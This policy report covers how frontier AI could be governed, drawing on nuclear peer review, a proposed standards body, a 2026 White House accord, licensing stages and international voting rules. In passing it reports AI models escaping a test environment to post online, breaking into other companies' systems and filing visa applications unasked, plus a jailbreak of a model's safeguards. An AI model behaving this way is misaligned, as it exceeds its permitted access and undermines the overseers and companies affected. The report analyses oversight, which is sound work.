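American reactors became much more reliable. In 1980 the average reactor had about seven unplanned automatic shutdowns a year, and by the late 1990s it had fewer than one. Plants produced less than 60 percent of their maximum output in 1980 and about 90 percent by the early 2000s. Frequent shutdowns are a sign of poor operation, so these figures are some evidence of safety, although they can't measure the risk of a rare disaster.

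It is hard to tell how much of this improvement INPO caused, because every American operator joined and there is no comparison group. The NRC also tightened its rules on training, control rooms and emergency planning after Three Mile Island. Later, companies that specialized in nuclear power bought plants from local utilities. The economists Lucas Davis and Catherine Wolfram estimated in 2012 that deregulation and consolidation improved operating performance by about 10 percent. Those changes came too late to explain the gains of the 1980s, for which INPO and the NRC probably both deserve some credit.

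INPO teams and NRC inspectors could both miss serious problems. In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten a large hole in the lid of the reactor vessel, leaving only a thin steel lining to hold in the pressure. The corrosion had gone on for years, during which both groups had visited the plant.

### WANO, the international version

The World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO) extended peer review to other countries after the Chernobyl disaster of 1986. Operators from both sides of the Cold War founded it in Moscow in 1989. Their cooperation is an encouraging precedent for American and Chinese AI developers, which could exchange accident reports before their governments agree on inspections.

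But WANO has always had less influence than INPO. It depends on national regulators of very uneven quality, and it has no worldwide insurer to reward good ratings. The owner of the Fukushima plant was a member when a tsunami caused three meltdowns there in 2011. At that time WANO mainly reviewed daily operation and paid little attention to whether a plant's design could survive such an event. Afterward it reviewed plants more often and began to cover emergency preparation and some aspects of design.

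### Hassabis's proposal for a standards body

On 14 July 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed an American standards body for frontier AI, modeled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA). FINRA is a private organization that writes rules for US stockbrokers, examines them and can fine or expel them. Brokerage firms fund it, and most must join to do business with the public. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a federal regulator, supervises it.

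In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, Hassabis proposes that the body choose a set of benchmarks and classify any model that scores above certain thresholds as frontier. Developers would voluntarily share their frontier models for review "up to 30 days before release". Reviewers would test for dangerous cyber and biological capabilities, deception, and attempts to get around safeguards. Once the tests had proved reliable, all frontier models would have to pass them to enter the US market, including foreign and open-weight models.

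Developers would provide most of the funding so that the body could afford skilled staff and large amounts of compute. It would update the tests perhaps every quarter and eventually write its own secret ones, since developers could train their models to do well on tests they had seen. It could also coordinate a slowdown among developers. Hassabis wanted independent members to hold a majority on the board and hoped the body would be working by the end of the year, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*. Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, preferred a federal agency that could block a release.

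A review "up to" 30 days before release has no minimum length, so a developer could share its model the day before. The review would also come too late to prevent accidents inside the company. Kahn describes an unreleased model, already in internal use at OpenAI, that spent an hour looking for weaknesses in its test environment, then broke out to post a result on GitHub, a public site for software. In *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy therefore want developers to commit to several years of funding and access, including access to unreleased models.

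Their other concern is who provides the funding. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks paid the agencies that rated their securities, and the ratings proved far too generous. Nguyen and colleagues would let industry pay for shared testing equipment but have neutral funders pay for the standards. They also doubt that allies would accept an American body financed by American companies as the judge of international standards.

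FINRA's record gives some support to this worry. Kahn reports that FINRA gained the power to label high-risk brokerage firms as "restricted" but applied the label to none in the first year, although a consulting firm identified at least 13 that seemed to qualify. A former head of enforcement said that some large firms found it cheaper to pay occasional fines than to follow the rules.

### What became of the proposal

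The White House considered creating such a body under the SEC. It was also preparing its own method for vetting models before release, but in August it decided to show the details only to selected companies (Forlini, 2026, *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*). Without those details, other governments can't adopt or criticize the method.

A draft executive order for the standards body then stalled. According to 李, in *谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织*, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia had publicly opposed it, and the White House told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to agree on standards within the industry first. The three companies now plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI without government oversight. Stan (2026) reported in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* that they hope to launch it by early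 2027.

The authority would set standards for testing models and reporting incidents, and certify outside auditors. Its founders have not decided whether it will test models itself, and its enforcement powers are unclear. Meta and many open-source developers would probably be outside the first round of assessments. Aidan Gomez, head of the Canadian developer Cohere, has accused the leading American companies of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026).

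Without federal supervision, a developer could leave the new authority whenever its standards became inconvenient. Stockbrokers can't ignore FINRA that way, because the law requires most of them to join and the SEC can step in. The new authority also couldn't safely organize a slowdown, since an agreement among competitors to limit their products might violate US antitrust law.

### The White House accord

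On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the heads of leading AI companies announced a voluntary accord, the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI (part of SpaceX) signed it, promising internal controls to monitor what their models can do, outside assessments, and a review of the results by an independent committee of each company's board. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, found no mechanism to enforce it.

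The companies also promised to stop their models from hacking or entering systems "in unintended ways", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). The promise applies both before and after release, so the accord covers the internal accidents that Hassabis's review would miss.

In October the government's new AI task force told companies to report and immediately correct any rogue behavior by their models. An Anthropic model under test had submitted visa applications, according to a State Department spokesman whom Gold (2026), in *Trump AI directive sparks questions*, cites. On 3 December the task force and the six companies agreed on the accord's first deadlines:

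- By 31 December 2026, each company forms an internal safety team, hires an external auditor and announces a plan for technical controls.
- By 31 January 2027, minimum internal standards are in place, and each company aims to have its board committee meet.

Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the accord sets no date for the auditors to finish. It also doesn't settle who is qualified to do the work. Avani Desai, who runs an auditing firm, asks in *Schellman CEO* (2026) who will audit the auditors. Another auditor argues in Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026) that without rules, careless firms will undercut careful ones. Both auditors would profit from a market for accredited audits, but the problem they describe is real when each company chooses and pays its own auditor.

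### Whether AI has what INPO had

The table compares INPO and WANO with Hassabis's original proposal and the accord.

| What helped INPO | INPO | WANO | Hassabis's proposal | White House accord |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert reviewers | Staff and engineers from other plants | Engineers from plants in other countries | Its own experts and national laboratories | Auditors with no set qualifications |
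| Regular, wide access | Whole plant, about every two years | Whole plant, less often | Models shortly before release | Not specified |
| Pressure from fellow executives | Ratings at an annual meeting | Weaker, through confidential reviews | Prestige of belonging | No shared ratings |
| A price for poor results | Higher insurance premiums | Few direct costs | Eventually, exclusion from the US market | None |
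| A regulator behind it | NRC can close a plant | Depends on the country | Federal oversight, later dropped from the companies' plan | No regulator with a duty to act |

Trump expects the companies to police one another because "their companies are at stake", according to *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards* (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026). INPO's founders reasoned similarly, and an accident at one AI developer does some damage to the others. After OpenAI and Anthropic reported that their agents had broken into other companies' systems, the whole industry came under pressure. In a September poll cited by The Straits Times, 73 percent of Americans worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm.

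But AI developers are direct rivals. Most American utilities in the 1980s had local monopolies, so a company lost nothing when a visiting engineer copied its maintenance schedule. An OpenAI engineer reviewing Anthropic could learn how to train a better model, and an accident at Anthropic might send customers to OpenAI. Peer reviewers should therefore look at security, incident response and the control of AI agents, and leave training methods to independent specialists.

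Insurance may become useful sooner than peer pressure. OpenAI faces a class action over the break-in at Hugging Face, and Anthropic has warned investors of "significant and unpredictable legal claims", according to Duball. If courts hold developers liable, insurers will want to know which developers are careful, though they still have few past losses to base prices on.

The largest gap is the lack of a regulator. The export-control order against Anthropic in June showed that the US government can stop a developer, but the government had no established procedure for deciding when to do so. Kahn reports that CAISI, the federal center that tests AI models, lost its director in July after about three months. The European Commission has stronger legal powers and could use the audits to decide which models to examine, provided the companies agreed to share the audits or the Commission demanded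 them. An international agency could accredit the auditors and compare their findings across countries, but a government would still have to act when a company ignored a bad report.

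## Licences, and authority over firms, states and armed forces

A licensing law requires a company to wait for approval, whereas a company can carry on after a bad audit. National regulators already license reactors, medicines and banks this way. An international licence for frontier AI would also need agreement on who must comply, which is harder to settle than the licensing procedure.

### The stages of a licence

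Belfield describes how national rules could develop into licensing. An international agency could follow much the same sequence. Member states would first have to make it illegal to train or release a covered model without a licence.

1. The developer notifies the agency of a planned training run, including its size, site and dates.
2. It submits a security and safety file, which covers what the model will probably be able to do, how the company will protect the weights, and which tests it will run. Nuclear operators submit a similar "safety case" before they build a plant.
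3. Testers examine unfinished versions of the model during training, and the agency can order a pause.
4. The agency tests the finished model together with its safeguards, and decides who may use it.
5. After release, the developer reports incidents and new ways around the safeguards. It applies again before any major change.

The security part of the file could use a five-level scale of protection from RAND, an American research organization. Belfield wrote in 2024 that no company had reached the third level, which is meant to stop criminal groups and disloyal employees. Only the top levels are meant to stop a foreign government. Requiring the fifth level at that time would have halted all frontier training, so an agency would have to raise its requirements in steps.

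Tests during training matter because a company can use a model internally, or have it stolen, long before release. If the agency orders a pause, auditors could check compliance by sending mathematical challenges to randomly chosen chips. A chip that responds late may be running an undeclared job.

The treaty also must specify what happens if the agency misses its deadline. Automatic approval would protect developers from delays but could let a dangerous model through. A compromise would allow a limited release to known customers, which the agency could reverse, but never the publication of weights.

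### What should trigger a licence

A developer must be able to tell before training a model whether it needs a licence, but it often learns what the model can do only after training it. A licence requirement that applies before training therefore has to be based on either the compute of the planned run or the developer's total compute. A threshold for the planned run goes out of date as methods improve, while one for total compute misses a small company that improves someone else's model.

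Capability is a better trigger for approval before release, because testers then have a finished model. The United States chose this trigger in the executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). The director of the National Security Agency decides which models the order covers, using classified tests of their hacking ability. Developers can't easily train a model to pass secret tests, but they have to ask the government whether their model is covered. A model that is poor at hacking but could help someone make a pathogen would fall outside the order.

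*Check Before Launch*, Sexton's (2026) memo for the think tank Third Way, would define frontier models by both training volume and capability. An agency could require large developers to file a notice for every big training run, but require approval only for models that reach a set level of dangerous capability.

### How many reviews the agency would have open

If ten developers each released four models a year and every release needed a 30-day review, the agency would receive 40 applications a year and have about 3.3 open on an average day (40 × 30/365). That number would double if reviews took 60 days.

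| Length of review | Reviews open on average | Share of the 91 days between a developer's releases |
|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 3.3 | 33% |
| 60 days | 6.6 | 66% |
| 90 days | 9.9 | 99% |

The agency would need spare capacity because releases tend to bunch together. Even if applications arrived at random, seven or more 30-day reviews would be open at once on about one day in twenty.

Extending a review from 30 days to 60 requires twice as many testers only if they work on it throughout. If applications wait longer in a queue, the agency needs no more staff, but every developer loses another month. Tom's Hardware reported that a draft of the American order had a 90-day window. Under a 90-day review, a developer that released a model every quarter would have one under review almost all year.

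The agency's workload also depends on what counts as a release. Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for example, share one underlying model but have different safeguards (Anthropic, *Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026). An agency could examine a shared model once and then test each set of safeguards.

Sexton puts the budget of CAISI, the American government's testing center, at $15 million. That would provide $375,000 for each of 40 reviews if CAISI spent nothing on other work. Sexton wants at least $100 million a year, or $2.5 million per review.

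### The American interventions of summer 2026

In the summer of 2026 the US government twice decided when a company could offer a frontier model, although no law set out a procedure for this. An executive order of 2 June had asked developers to let the government examine covered models for up to 30 days before sharing them with other trusted partners. Participation was voluntary, and the order stated that its section on frontier models did not authorize mandatory licensing.

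Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. Three days later, the company received an export-control directive that barred all foreign nationals from both models, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the directive gave no specific details of the government's concern.

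The government had learned of a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic found that weaker models could do the same. It still trained a new filter, which blocks the technique more than 99 percent of the time but also stops harmless requests more often.

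On 26 June the government let some American organizations use Mythos 5 again, and on 30 June it lifted the controls on both models. Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary, wrote that officials had worked with the company to "analyze and approve" Fable 5, according to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*.

OpenAI avoided a government order by agreeing to a request to stagger the release of GPT-5.6. On 26 June it offered the model only to a small group of customers, after giving officials their names and receiving feedback. A researcher quoted in *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026) calls the government's approach "a backdoor licensing regime". The public got access on 9 July, after the government approved it. Altman said that OpenAI had made "many changes" during the talks but did not describe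 them (Smillie, 2026, *Altman says OpenAI made 'many changes' during talks with U.S.*).

Both cases took less than three weeks, within the government's own 30-day window. But the government had published no test that the models had to pass and offered no clear route of appeal. Without written reasons, other developers could not learn what to do differently. As of 10 September, the White House had still not published its framework for such reviews, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

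Testing before release did not protect Anthropic from the order. The company had worked with the government on tests for weeks, but Sexton writes that the officials who heard about the Amazon report had not taken part in those tests. A government could likewise ban a model that an international agency had just licensed. The treaty could at least require that government to send the agency its evidence within a few days.

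The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* warns that a president could secretly favor a company he had invested in. The think tank wants Congress to require disclosure and court review, and perhaps to keep for itself the power to overturn a restriction. An international agency would need similar safeguards, such as published criteria, written reasons and an appeals panel independent of its council.

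Anthropic and OpenAI disagree about how much power a reviewer should have. Anthropic supports a power to block unsafe releases under a transparent process set by law. The evaluator in OpenAI's June proposal for federal regulation would have no power to block a release, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*.

### Delay, capture and open weights

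According to The Next Web, AI companies have argued that mandatory testing would slow innovation and help Chinese rivals that face no equivalent rule. An international licence would address the concern about Chinese rivals if China joined, but worsen it if China stayed out. Delaying a model's release can also harm safety, because defenders use the same models to find and fix flaws. Sexton would give trusted defenders of critical infrastructure access first. The developer can keep using the model internally during the review, so a long review protects the public only if the licence also covers internal use.

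Licensing can also help incumbents. Stan (2026) reports in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that more than 25 organizations from the left and right asked the White House to publish its framework. Officials had largely left smaller and open-source developers out of the preview. Publication would remove the advantage of seeing the framework early, but developers would still bear the cost of preparing an application. Belfield expects this to be a small fraction of the cost of a frontier training run. That should reassure the largest developers, but it is less reassuring for a company that reaches the frontier with an unusually cheap run. The agency could charge such companies less and provide testing tools, and it should not let a rival's employees judge their applications.

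Open-weight models need the strictest review before release, because nobody can recall them. *The Open-Weight Paradox* points out that under EU rules, people who modify a model take on a provider's duties only if the modification is significant, and removing safeguards takes too little computing to count as significant. Testers should therefore assume that the safeguards will be removed and judge the model without them.

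The same paper's main objection is that restrictions push people toward unmonitored tools. It cites a network that smuggled at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips, and a survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders in which 69 percent knew or suspected that employees were using forbidden AI tools. These examples show that people evade restrictions, but not that refusing to license one dangerous model would make the world less safe. A developer could offer the model as a monitored service first and apply to publish the weights later. That would meet some of the demand, but it would not satisfy countries that want to run models on their own computers.

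A licence refusal would not bind a developer in a country outside the agreement. Members could keep the developer's model off their markets, as Hassabis' standards body would in the United States, but anyone elsewhere could still download published weights. An international licence for open models therefore depends on every country that can produce them joining the agreement.

### Bodies that deal with companies directly

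Most international organizations bind only states, but the four below deal with companies directly.

| Body | Power over companies | Legal consent |
|---|---|---|
| Euratom, the European nuclear community | Inspects civilian nuclear operators and can penalize them | A treaty that every member ratified and that binds companies directly |
| International Seabed Authority | Grants contracts to explore for minerals on the international seabed | The UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, a sponsoring state, and the company's signature |
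| European Central Bank | Supervises the largest banks in the euro area and can withdraw a bank's licence | A clause in the EU treaties, and a regulation that all member governments approved |
| European medicines procedure | Approves a medicine for the whole EU after one application | An EU regulation, which a majority of governments and the European Parliament can pass |

Under the Euratom treaty of 1957, nuclear operators send their accounts directly to the European Commission. The Commission's inspectors have a right of access to relevant places, records and people. If an operator resists, the Commission can ask the president of the EU's Court of Justice for an order. Penalties range from a warning to the removal of nuclear material. In 1990 the Commission put a German fuel manufacturer under outside administration for four months.

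The European Central Bank has supervised banks since 2014. Joint teams of its staff and national supervisors oversee just over 100 large banks, while national authorities handle most of the everyday supervision of smaller ones. The AI industry has a similar structure, with a few very large developers and many small ones. An agency could supervise the large developers itself and leave the rest to national regulators.

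Experts from national authorities assess applications for medicines through the European Medicines Agency, and the European Commission makes the legal decision. The 2004 regulation gives the experts up to 210 days, not counting the time a company takes to answer questions. That would be far too slow for a developer with four releases a year, but separating scientific advice from the legal decision is useful.

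These three European systems rest on EU law, which national courts apply to companies and the Court of Justice interprets. No such legal order exists worldwide, but the International Seabed Authority manages without one by using contracts and state sponsorship. A company must find a member state to sponsor it before signing a contract with the authority, which can suspend or end the contract if the company breaks it. The sponsoring state must supervise the company under national law. In 2011, an international tribunal advised that a state that does this properly is not automatically liable for damage the company causes.

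The International Seabed Authority can give companies secure title to what they mine, which they need because no state owns the international seabed. AI developers, however, work in data centers on national territory and need no title from anyone abroad. Even seabed mining companies may still try to bypass the authority. In 2025 The Metals Company, a Canadian firm whose subsidiaries had contracts with the authority, applied to mine under the law of the United States, which has never joined the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea. An AI developer could likewise look for a friendly government outside an AI treaty.

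Direct orders to American companies would also face a legal obstacle. In *NRDC v. EPA* (2006), a federal appeals court refused to treat later decisions by the members of the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the ozone layer, as binding American law, because it thought this would raise serious constitutional questions about giving lawmaking power to an international body. Congress would have to pass a law to give the agency's findings legal effect. There is a precedent for inspections, since the American law implementing the Chemical Weapons Convention lets officials obtain a warrant when a company refuses to admit inspectors.

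A version of the medicines procedure would probably work best. The agency's experts would test a model and give an opinion, and the developer's government would grant or refuse the licence. That government would have to explain any departure from the opinion, and other members could keep the model off their markets. Developers would deal with one team of testers, and no state would give an outside body the final decision about its companies. The procedure would do little about a model that a company used only in its own country with its government's approval.

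### Three ways of treating armed forces

The Chicago Convention on civil aviation excludes state aircraft, which it defines as aircraft used in military, customs and police services. The classification depends on use rather than design, so the US Navy's patrol version of the Boeing 737 is a state aircraft even though a 737 carrying tourists is a civil one. The exclusion has a drawback, because state aircraft need special permission to fly over another country.

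Nuclear safeguards cover more in some states than in others. The five nuclear-weapon states open only civilian sites of their own choosing, and the IAEA inspects only a few of those. Other members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty have agreements that cover all their nuclear material, with one narrow exemption. A state may withdraw material for a military use other than weapons, such as submarine fuel. It must tell the IAEA about the activity and agree with it on how long safeguards will be suspended. Safeguards resume when the material returns to peaceful use. No state has yet used this exemption, but Australia and Brazil, which both plan to have nuclear-powered submarines, have been negotiating terms with the IAEA.

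The Chemical Weapons Convention applies fully to armed forces. Inspectors visit military depots, and challenge inspections can be held at any base. Armed forces may still use toxic chemicals for purposes that don't depend on their toxicity, such as rocket fuel, and each state may keep small amounts of nerve agent to test protective equipment. Governments accepted these rules because they were giving up chemical weapons altogether, whereas none of the leading powers proposes to give up military AI.

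Lawmakers have so far followed the aviation model by exempting military AI. The EU's AI Act does not apply to systems used only for military, defense or national security purposes, and the Council of Europe's 2024 AI convention excludes national defense.

### A training run relabeled as military

Suppose a developer plans a training run that needs a licence and expects the agency to demand six months of changes. The developer could sign a contract with the defense ministry and declare the run military, even though the engineers, the data center and most of the training data stay the same. Such a contract would be easy to arrange because frontier developers already work for armed forces. OpenAI, for example, has agreed to provide AI on the US military's classified systems, according to the Center for American Progress.

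| Rule for armed forces | What the new label achieves | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Exclude them | The run leaves the agency's view | Any developer with a friendly ministry can escape |
| Include them on the same terms | Nothing | Major military powers would probably refuse to join |
| Include them with managed access | Less foreign scrutiny, but the run still needs a licence | The agency depends partly on the ministry's own testers |

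If the treaty excludes armed forces, it should at least copy the aviation rule that classifies aircraft by how they are used. The developer of an exempt military model would then need a full licence, with records from the whole training run, before selling the model to civilians. This would discourage a company that mainly wants customers from relying on the exemption, but it would not affect one that used the model to speed up its own research, which may be the more dangerous case.

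Even an exclusion that covered few chips would also allow large training runs. About 8,000 of the chips in the earlier inspection example could complete a run of 10²⁶ FLOP in a year. A limit on exempt chips would therefore have to be so low that no leading military power would be likely to accept it.

Including armed forces on the same terms formally closes this gap. But a defence ministry might have to show foreign testers a model trained on secret data, including intelligence about the testers' own countries' forces. Governments that signed anyway would have a reason to move such work to undeclared sites. The agency would then know less about the most sensitive models than it would have under weaker requirements.

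Under managed access, which limits what inspectors see, the ministry would declare the site, its chips and the compute used in each large run. The agency's inspectors would check that declaration and the security of the weights. Testers with national security clearance would run agreed tests and report only whether the model had crossed a danger level. As with submarine fuel, the ministry would have to declare the military purpose in advance. Full licensing would apply as soon as anyone used the model for anything else, including the developer's own civilian research. A developer would gain little by relabeling a civilian run as military, because the run would still need a notice, a security file and a test result.

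The ministry's testers could lie about the result, and foreign inspectors would find such a lie much harder to detect than a false count of chips. Managed access is still the best of the three for training, because the agency would at least know about the run and its size. The treaty should leave the use of AI in weapons and military operations to separate talks, since officers would not let an agency review their targeting software and the agency doesn't need to see that software to monitor training.

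The United States and China may accept even this only if each gets the same access to the other's sites. Until then, they could voluntarily open their civilian data centers first, following the voluntary offers made by the nuclear-weapon states. The agency should then state publicly that its conclusions cover only those centers. It should also ask both governments how many chips their militaries hold in total, so that a sudden transfer from a commercial developer would show up in the figures.

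## Membership and voting

The founding governments write most of an agency's rules, and its voting procedure determines how easily later members can change them. The founders can invite every state from the start, or begin as a small group and admit others later.

### A universal body or a founding club

A universal body has the best claim to speak for everyone a dangerous model could harm. In July 2026 Guterres told a conference in Shanghai that "every nation needs a seat at the table", according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). Universal membership also leaves developers who dislike the rules with fewer places to move to.

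The drawback is that this takes time. Governments began work on the World Health Organization's Pandemic Agreement in 2021 and adopted the main text in 2025. Before anyone could sign it, they had to agree on an annex about sharing pathogen samples, and ASIL's *Building the Ship while Sailing* notes that the agreement then needs at least 60 ratifications. Think Global Health's *Negotiators Finalize Terms for the Pandemic Agreement* recounts that negotiators finished the main text even though the United States was leaving the organization. A health agreement can still be useful without the United States, but an AI agency without it would be unable to monitor most of the developers it was meant to oversee.

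Most members of a universal body would vote on inspections that they would never have to host. In February 2026 the UN General Assembly approved the members of its AI scientific panel over strong American objections, according to LexisNexis' *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on impact of artificial intelligence* (2026). The majority could do this because the panel only writes reports, but it could not have put inspectors into an American data center by a vote in the Assembly.

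A club can start sooner because its members already agree on more. The FATF began in 1989 with 16 members, mostly rich countries, and admitted China in 2007 and India in 2010. The Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence, which promotes responsible development, started with 15 members in 2020 and now has 46 countries and the European Union, according to the OECD's *About our work, partnerships and governance*. Much of that growth came in 2024, when the partnership merged with the OECD's own work on AI and took in all the OECD's members. The partnership also requires very little of its members, so it is weaker evidence than the FATF of how a club with demanding rules can grow.

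Countries that join a club late have to accept rules they did not write, and existing members can make them wait. China negotiated for 15 years before it joined the World Trade Organization. An AI club could reduce these problems by publishing its entry conditions and promising to review its main rules every few years, with newcomers voting.

An AI agency could also have two classes of member from the start. The *Agreement on the Establishment of the Global Green Growth Institute* distinguishes contributing members, which give at least $15 million over three years or $10 million over the first two, from participating members, which give less. An AI agency could instead base its classes on which states host frontier developers or very large data centers. Host states would have more say over inspections, while all members would vote on general policy and on how to share benefits. Starting with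 a club of this kind is probably better for an agency with rights of entry, because a conference of all states could spend years negotiating a text that the host states then declined to ratify.

### The World AI Cooperation Organization

China chose universal membership, at least on paper, for the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO). It proposed the organization on 26 July 2025, according to CGTN (2026), and 29 states signed the founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2026) lists Kazakhstan, Laos, Pakistan, Russia and Indonesia among the signatories. Most of the governments in Shanghai that week did not sign. The conference that opened the next day drew official representatives of 102 countries and international organizations, according to the Shanghai government's *WAIC 2026 seals major deals, deepens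 global ties* (2026).

Dominica signed on 30 July, and Brunei, Georgia, Iran, Sudan, Tanzania, Togo and Vietnam followed the next day (Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026)). This brought the number of signatories to 37. In November, China's foreign ministry counted 38 founding members, according to Yicai (2026), without naming the newest.

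No G7 country has signed. Every EU state, South Korea, Australia and India also stayed out of the first round, according to *WAICO emerges* by Hárs (2026), who teaches international law in Budapest. Hárs suggests that the United States stayed out because it opposes regulation, the EU because it already has its own law, and India because Pakistan is a member. SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* lists 37 states, of which 16 are Asian (counting Russia), 13 African, five Latin American or Caribbean and three European. SESEC, a European project that follows standards policy in China, cites a Chinese estimate that they cover nearly half the world's population and territory, but their share of the population is closer to two fifths.

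The American government may force some of these countries to choose between the American and Chinese camps. In August it was drafting a letter to tell 35 countries that they could not belong to both, according to *China's AI alliance keeps growing, just as Washington tells countries to choose* (2026).

WAICO's agreement covers only civilian AI. Magliveras says the organization is meant to match suppliers of AI with countries that need it, train people, encourage open-source work, and align members' strategies, rules and technical standards. It has no power to inspect, license or punish anyone. Veronika Blablová, a researcher quoted in CEIAS's *China's World AI Cooperation Organization and the future of AI governance*, thinks it may be a mistake to see WAICO mainly as a body that sets norms, because Chinese officials put so much weight on development. When the organization was launched, Xi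 Jinping promised developing countries 5,000 AI training places over five years, an average of 1,000 a year, according to China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026).

WAICO has only two organs, a Council and a Secretariat. All members sit on the Council, which elects its chair taking geographical balance into account and can admit observers. Any state may apply to join, and the Council approves new members. Dues follow the Universal Postal Union's contribution classes, and WAICO may also accept money from companies and individuals if the Council agrees. Members must give at least a year's notice before leaving.

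The Council needs two thirds of its members present to meet, and it tries to decide by consensus. If that fails, a two-thirds majority of members present and voting can decide. With 38 members, 26 would have to attend, and 18 votes would be enough if all 26 voted. China has one vote and no veto. Its influence will come from hosting the headquarters and from having far more AI to offer than any other member. SESEC leaves open whether members will have real influence or will adopt Chinese standards in practice.

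The agreement creating the World AI Cooperation Organization needs three ratifications to enter into force. China's legislature ratified it on 6 November (Xinhua, *China passes law against cross-border corruption*, 2026), and Russia's government accepted it on 18 November (Vesti.ru, *Принято соглашение о создании Всемирной организации сотрудничества по ИИ*, 2026). A third ratification does not appear to have followed by early December. Magliveras warns that two members could end up running an organization of three, because two would make a quorum. He thinks one vote could then carry a decision. But decisions need two thirds of the votes, which rounds up to two when both members vote, so one vote would be enough only if the other member abstained.

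WAICO went from proposal to signature in less than a year, which shows how quickly a government can found an international organization if it asks members to give up almost nothing. That speed is not evidence that the same 38 governments, or China itself, would have signed an agreement that provided for inspectors.

### Starting without China or without the United States

A club of the United States and its allies could cover OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, as well as the countries that supply advanced chips and the machines to make them. Its members could agree on tests, security standards and incident reports, and it could grow out of a US-led forum like the one Altman proposed. But Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that Chinese developers were only about six months behind, so the club could not ask its own developers to slow down for long. People in member countries could still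 download Chinese open-weight models.

An agency that started without the United States might include China and could set conditions for selling American models in its members' markets. But it would learn nothing about how American companies trained those models or used them internally, and its members would have little to threaten the U.S. government with.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty is a precedent for starting without important states. France and China had both tested nuclear weapons before the treaty opened for signature in 1968, and neither joined until 1992. It still helped limit the number of other countries with nuclear weapons. But AI developers can catch up with one another in months, so an agency meant to restrain them could not wait 24 years for a leading country to join.

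Which countries need to join at the start depends on the main danger. If it is carelessness, the founders can start without China, because a good safety standard helps the countries that adopt it even when others don't. If it is a race, the United States and China have to be bound on the same day, even if no other country joins at first. Of the two incomplete groups, the one without China would cover more of frontier AI development. Its founders should avoid making a later agreement with China harder, for instance by requiring members to leave WAICO. They could also send China their test methods and incident reports from the first year, so that later negotiations would start from shared measurements.

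### Voting rules in use

| Body | Rule | Who can block a decision alone |
|---|---|---|
| UN General Assembly | One state, one vote, with two thirds for important questions | Nobody |
| IAEA Board of Governors | 35 states with one vote each, usually a simple majority | Nobody |
| ICAO Council | 36 states with one vote each, two thirds to adopt a standard | Nobody |
| FATF | Consensus | In principle, any member |
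| International Monetary Fund (IMF) | Votes mostly by financial quota, 85 percent for the biggest decisions | The United States, with about 16.5 percent |
| Intelsat from 1973 | Votes by investment share, with a cap of 40 percent | Nobody |
| Council of the EU | Usually 55 percent of states with 65 percent of the population | Nobody |
| UN Security Council | Nine of 15 votes, and no veto | Each of the five permanent members |

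The IAEA gives the leading nuclear states a secure place on its Board of Governors but no veto. Each year the outgoing Board designates 13 members as the most advanced in nuclear technology, either worldwide or in their region. The General Conference elects the other 22 for two-year terms. In June 2025 the Board found against Iran by 19 votes to three, with 11 abstentions, although Russia and China voted against the finding.

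ICAO's member states elect its entire council every three years. Eleven seats go to states of chief importance in air transport, 12 to those that contribute most to air navigation, and 13 to states that make the council geographically representative. A large aviation country can therefore lose, as Russia did in 2022 and again in 2025. An AI agency should probably copy the IAEA's way of filling seats instead. If the United States or China lost an election, it would be more likely to leave the agency than to accept inspections ordered by the council.

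The FATF's consensus rule suits a group whose members mostly want the same thing, but it makes listing a country difficult if that country, like Russia, has allies among them.

Votes in the IMF depend on members' financial contributions, and a country with a veto can block changes that would reduce its share. Members agreed in 2010 to give emerging economies more votes, but the change took effect only in 2016 because the US Congress delayed its approval. Such delays would be a bigger problem for an AI agency, because a distribution of votes based on compute or investment could be out of date before members had ratified it. The agreement should therefore include a formula for recalculating votes every year or two.

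Intelsat is the most useful precedent for a technology in which one country leads. The United States and its partners founded it in 1964 to run a global communications satellite network. Comsat, the company that represented the United States, began with about 61 percent of the investment and of the votes. It could not make major decisions alone, because these required at least 12.5 percentage points more than the largest member's share. Under the permanent agreement of 1973, shares followed each member's use of the satellites, and no governor could cast more than 40 percent of the votes. A decision needed the support of either at least four governors who together held two thirds of the votes, or all but three governors, whatever their shares.

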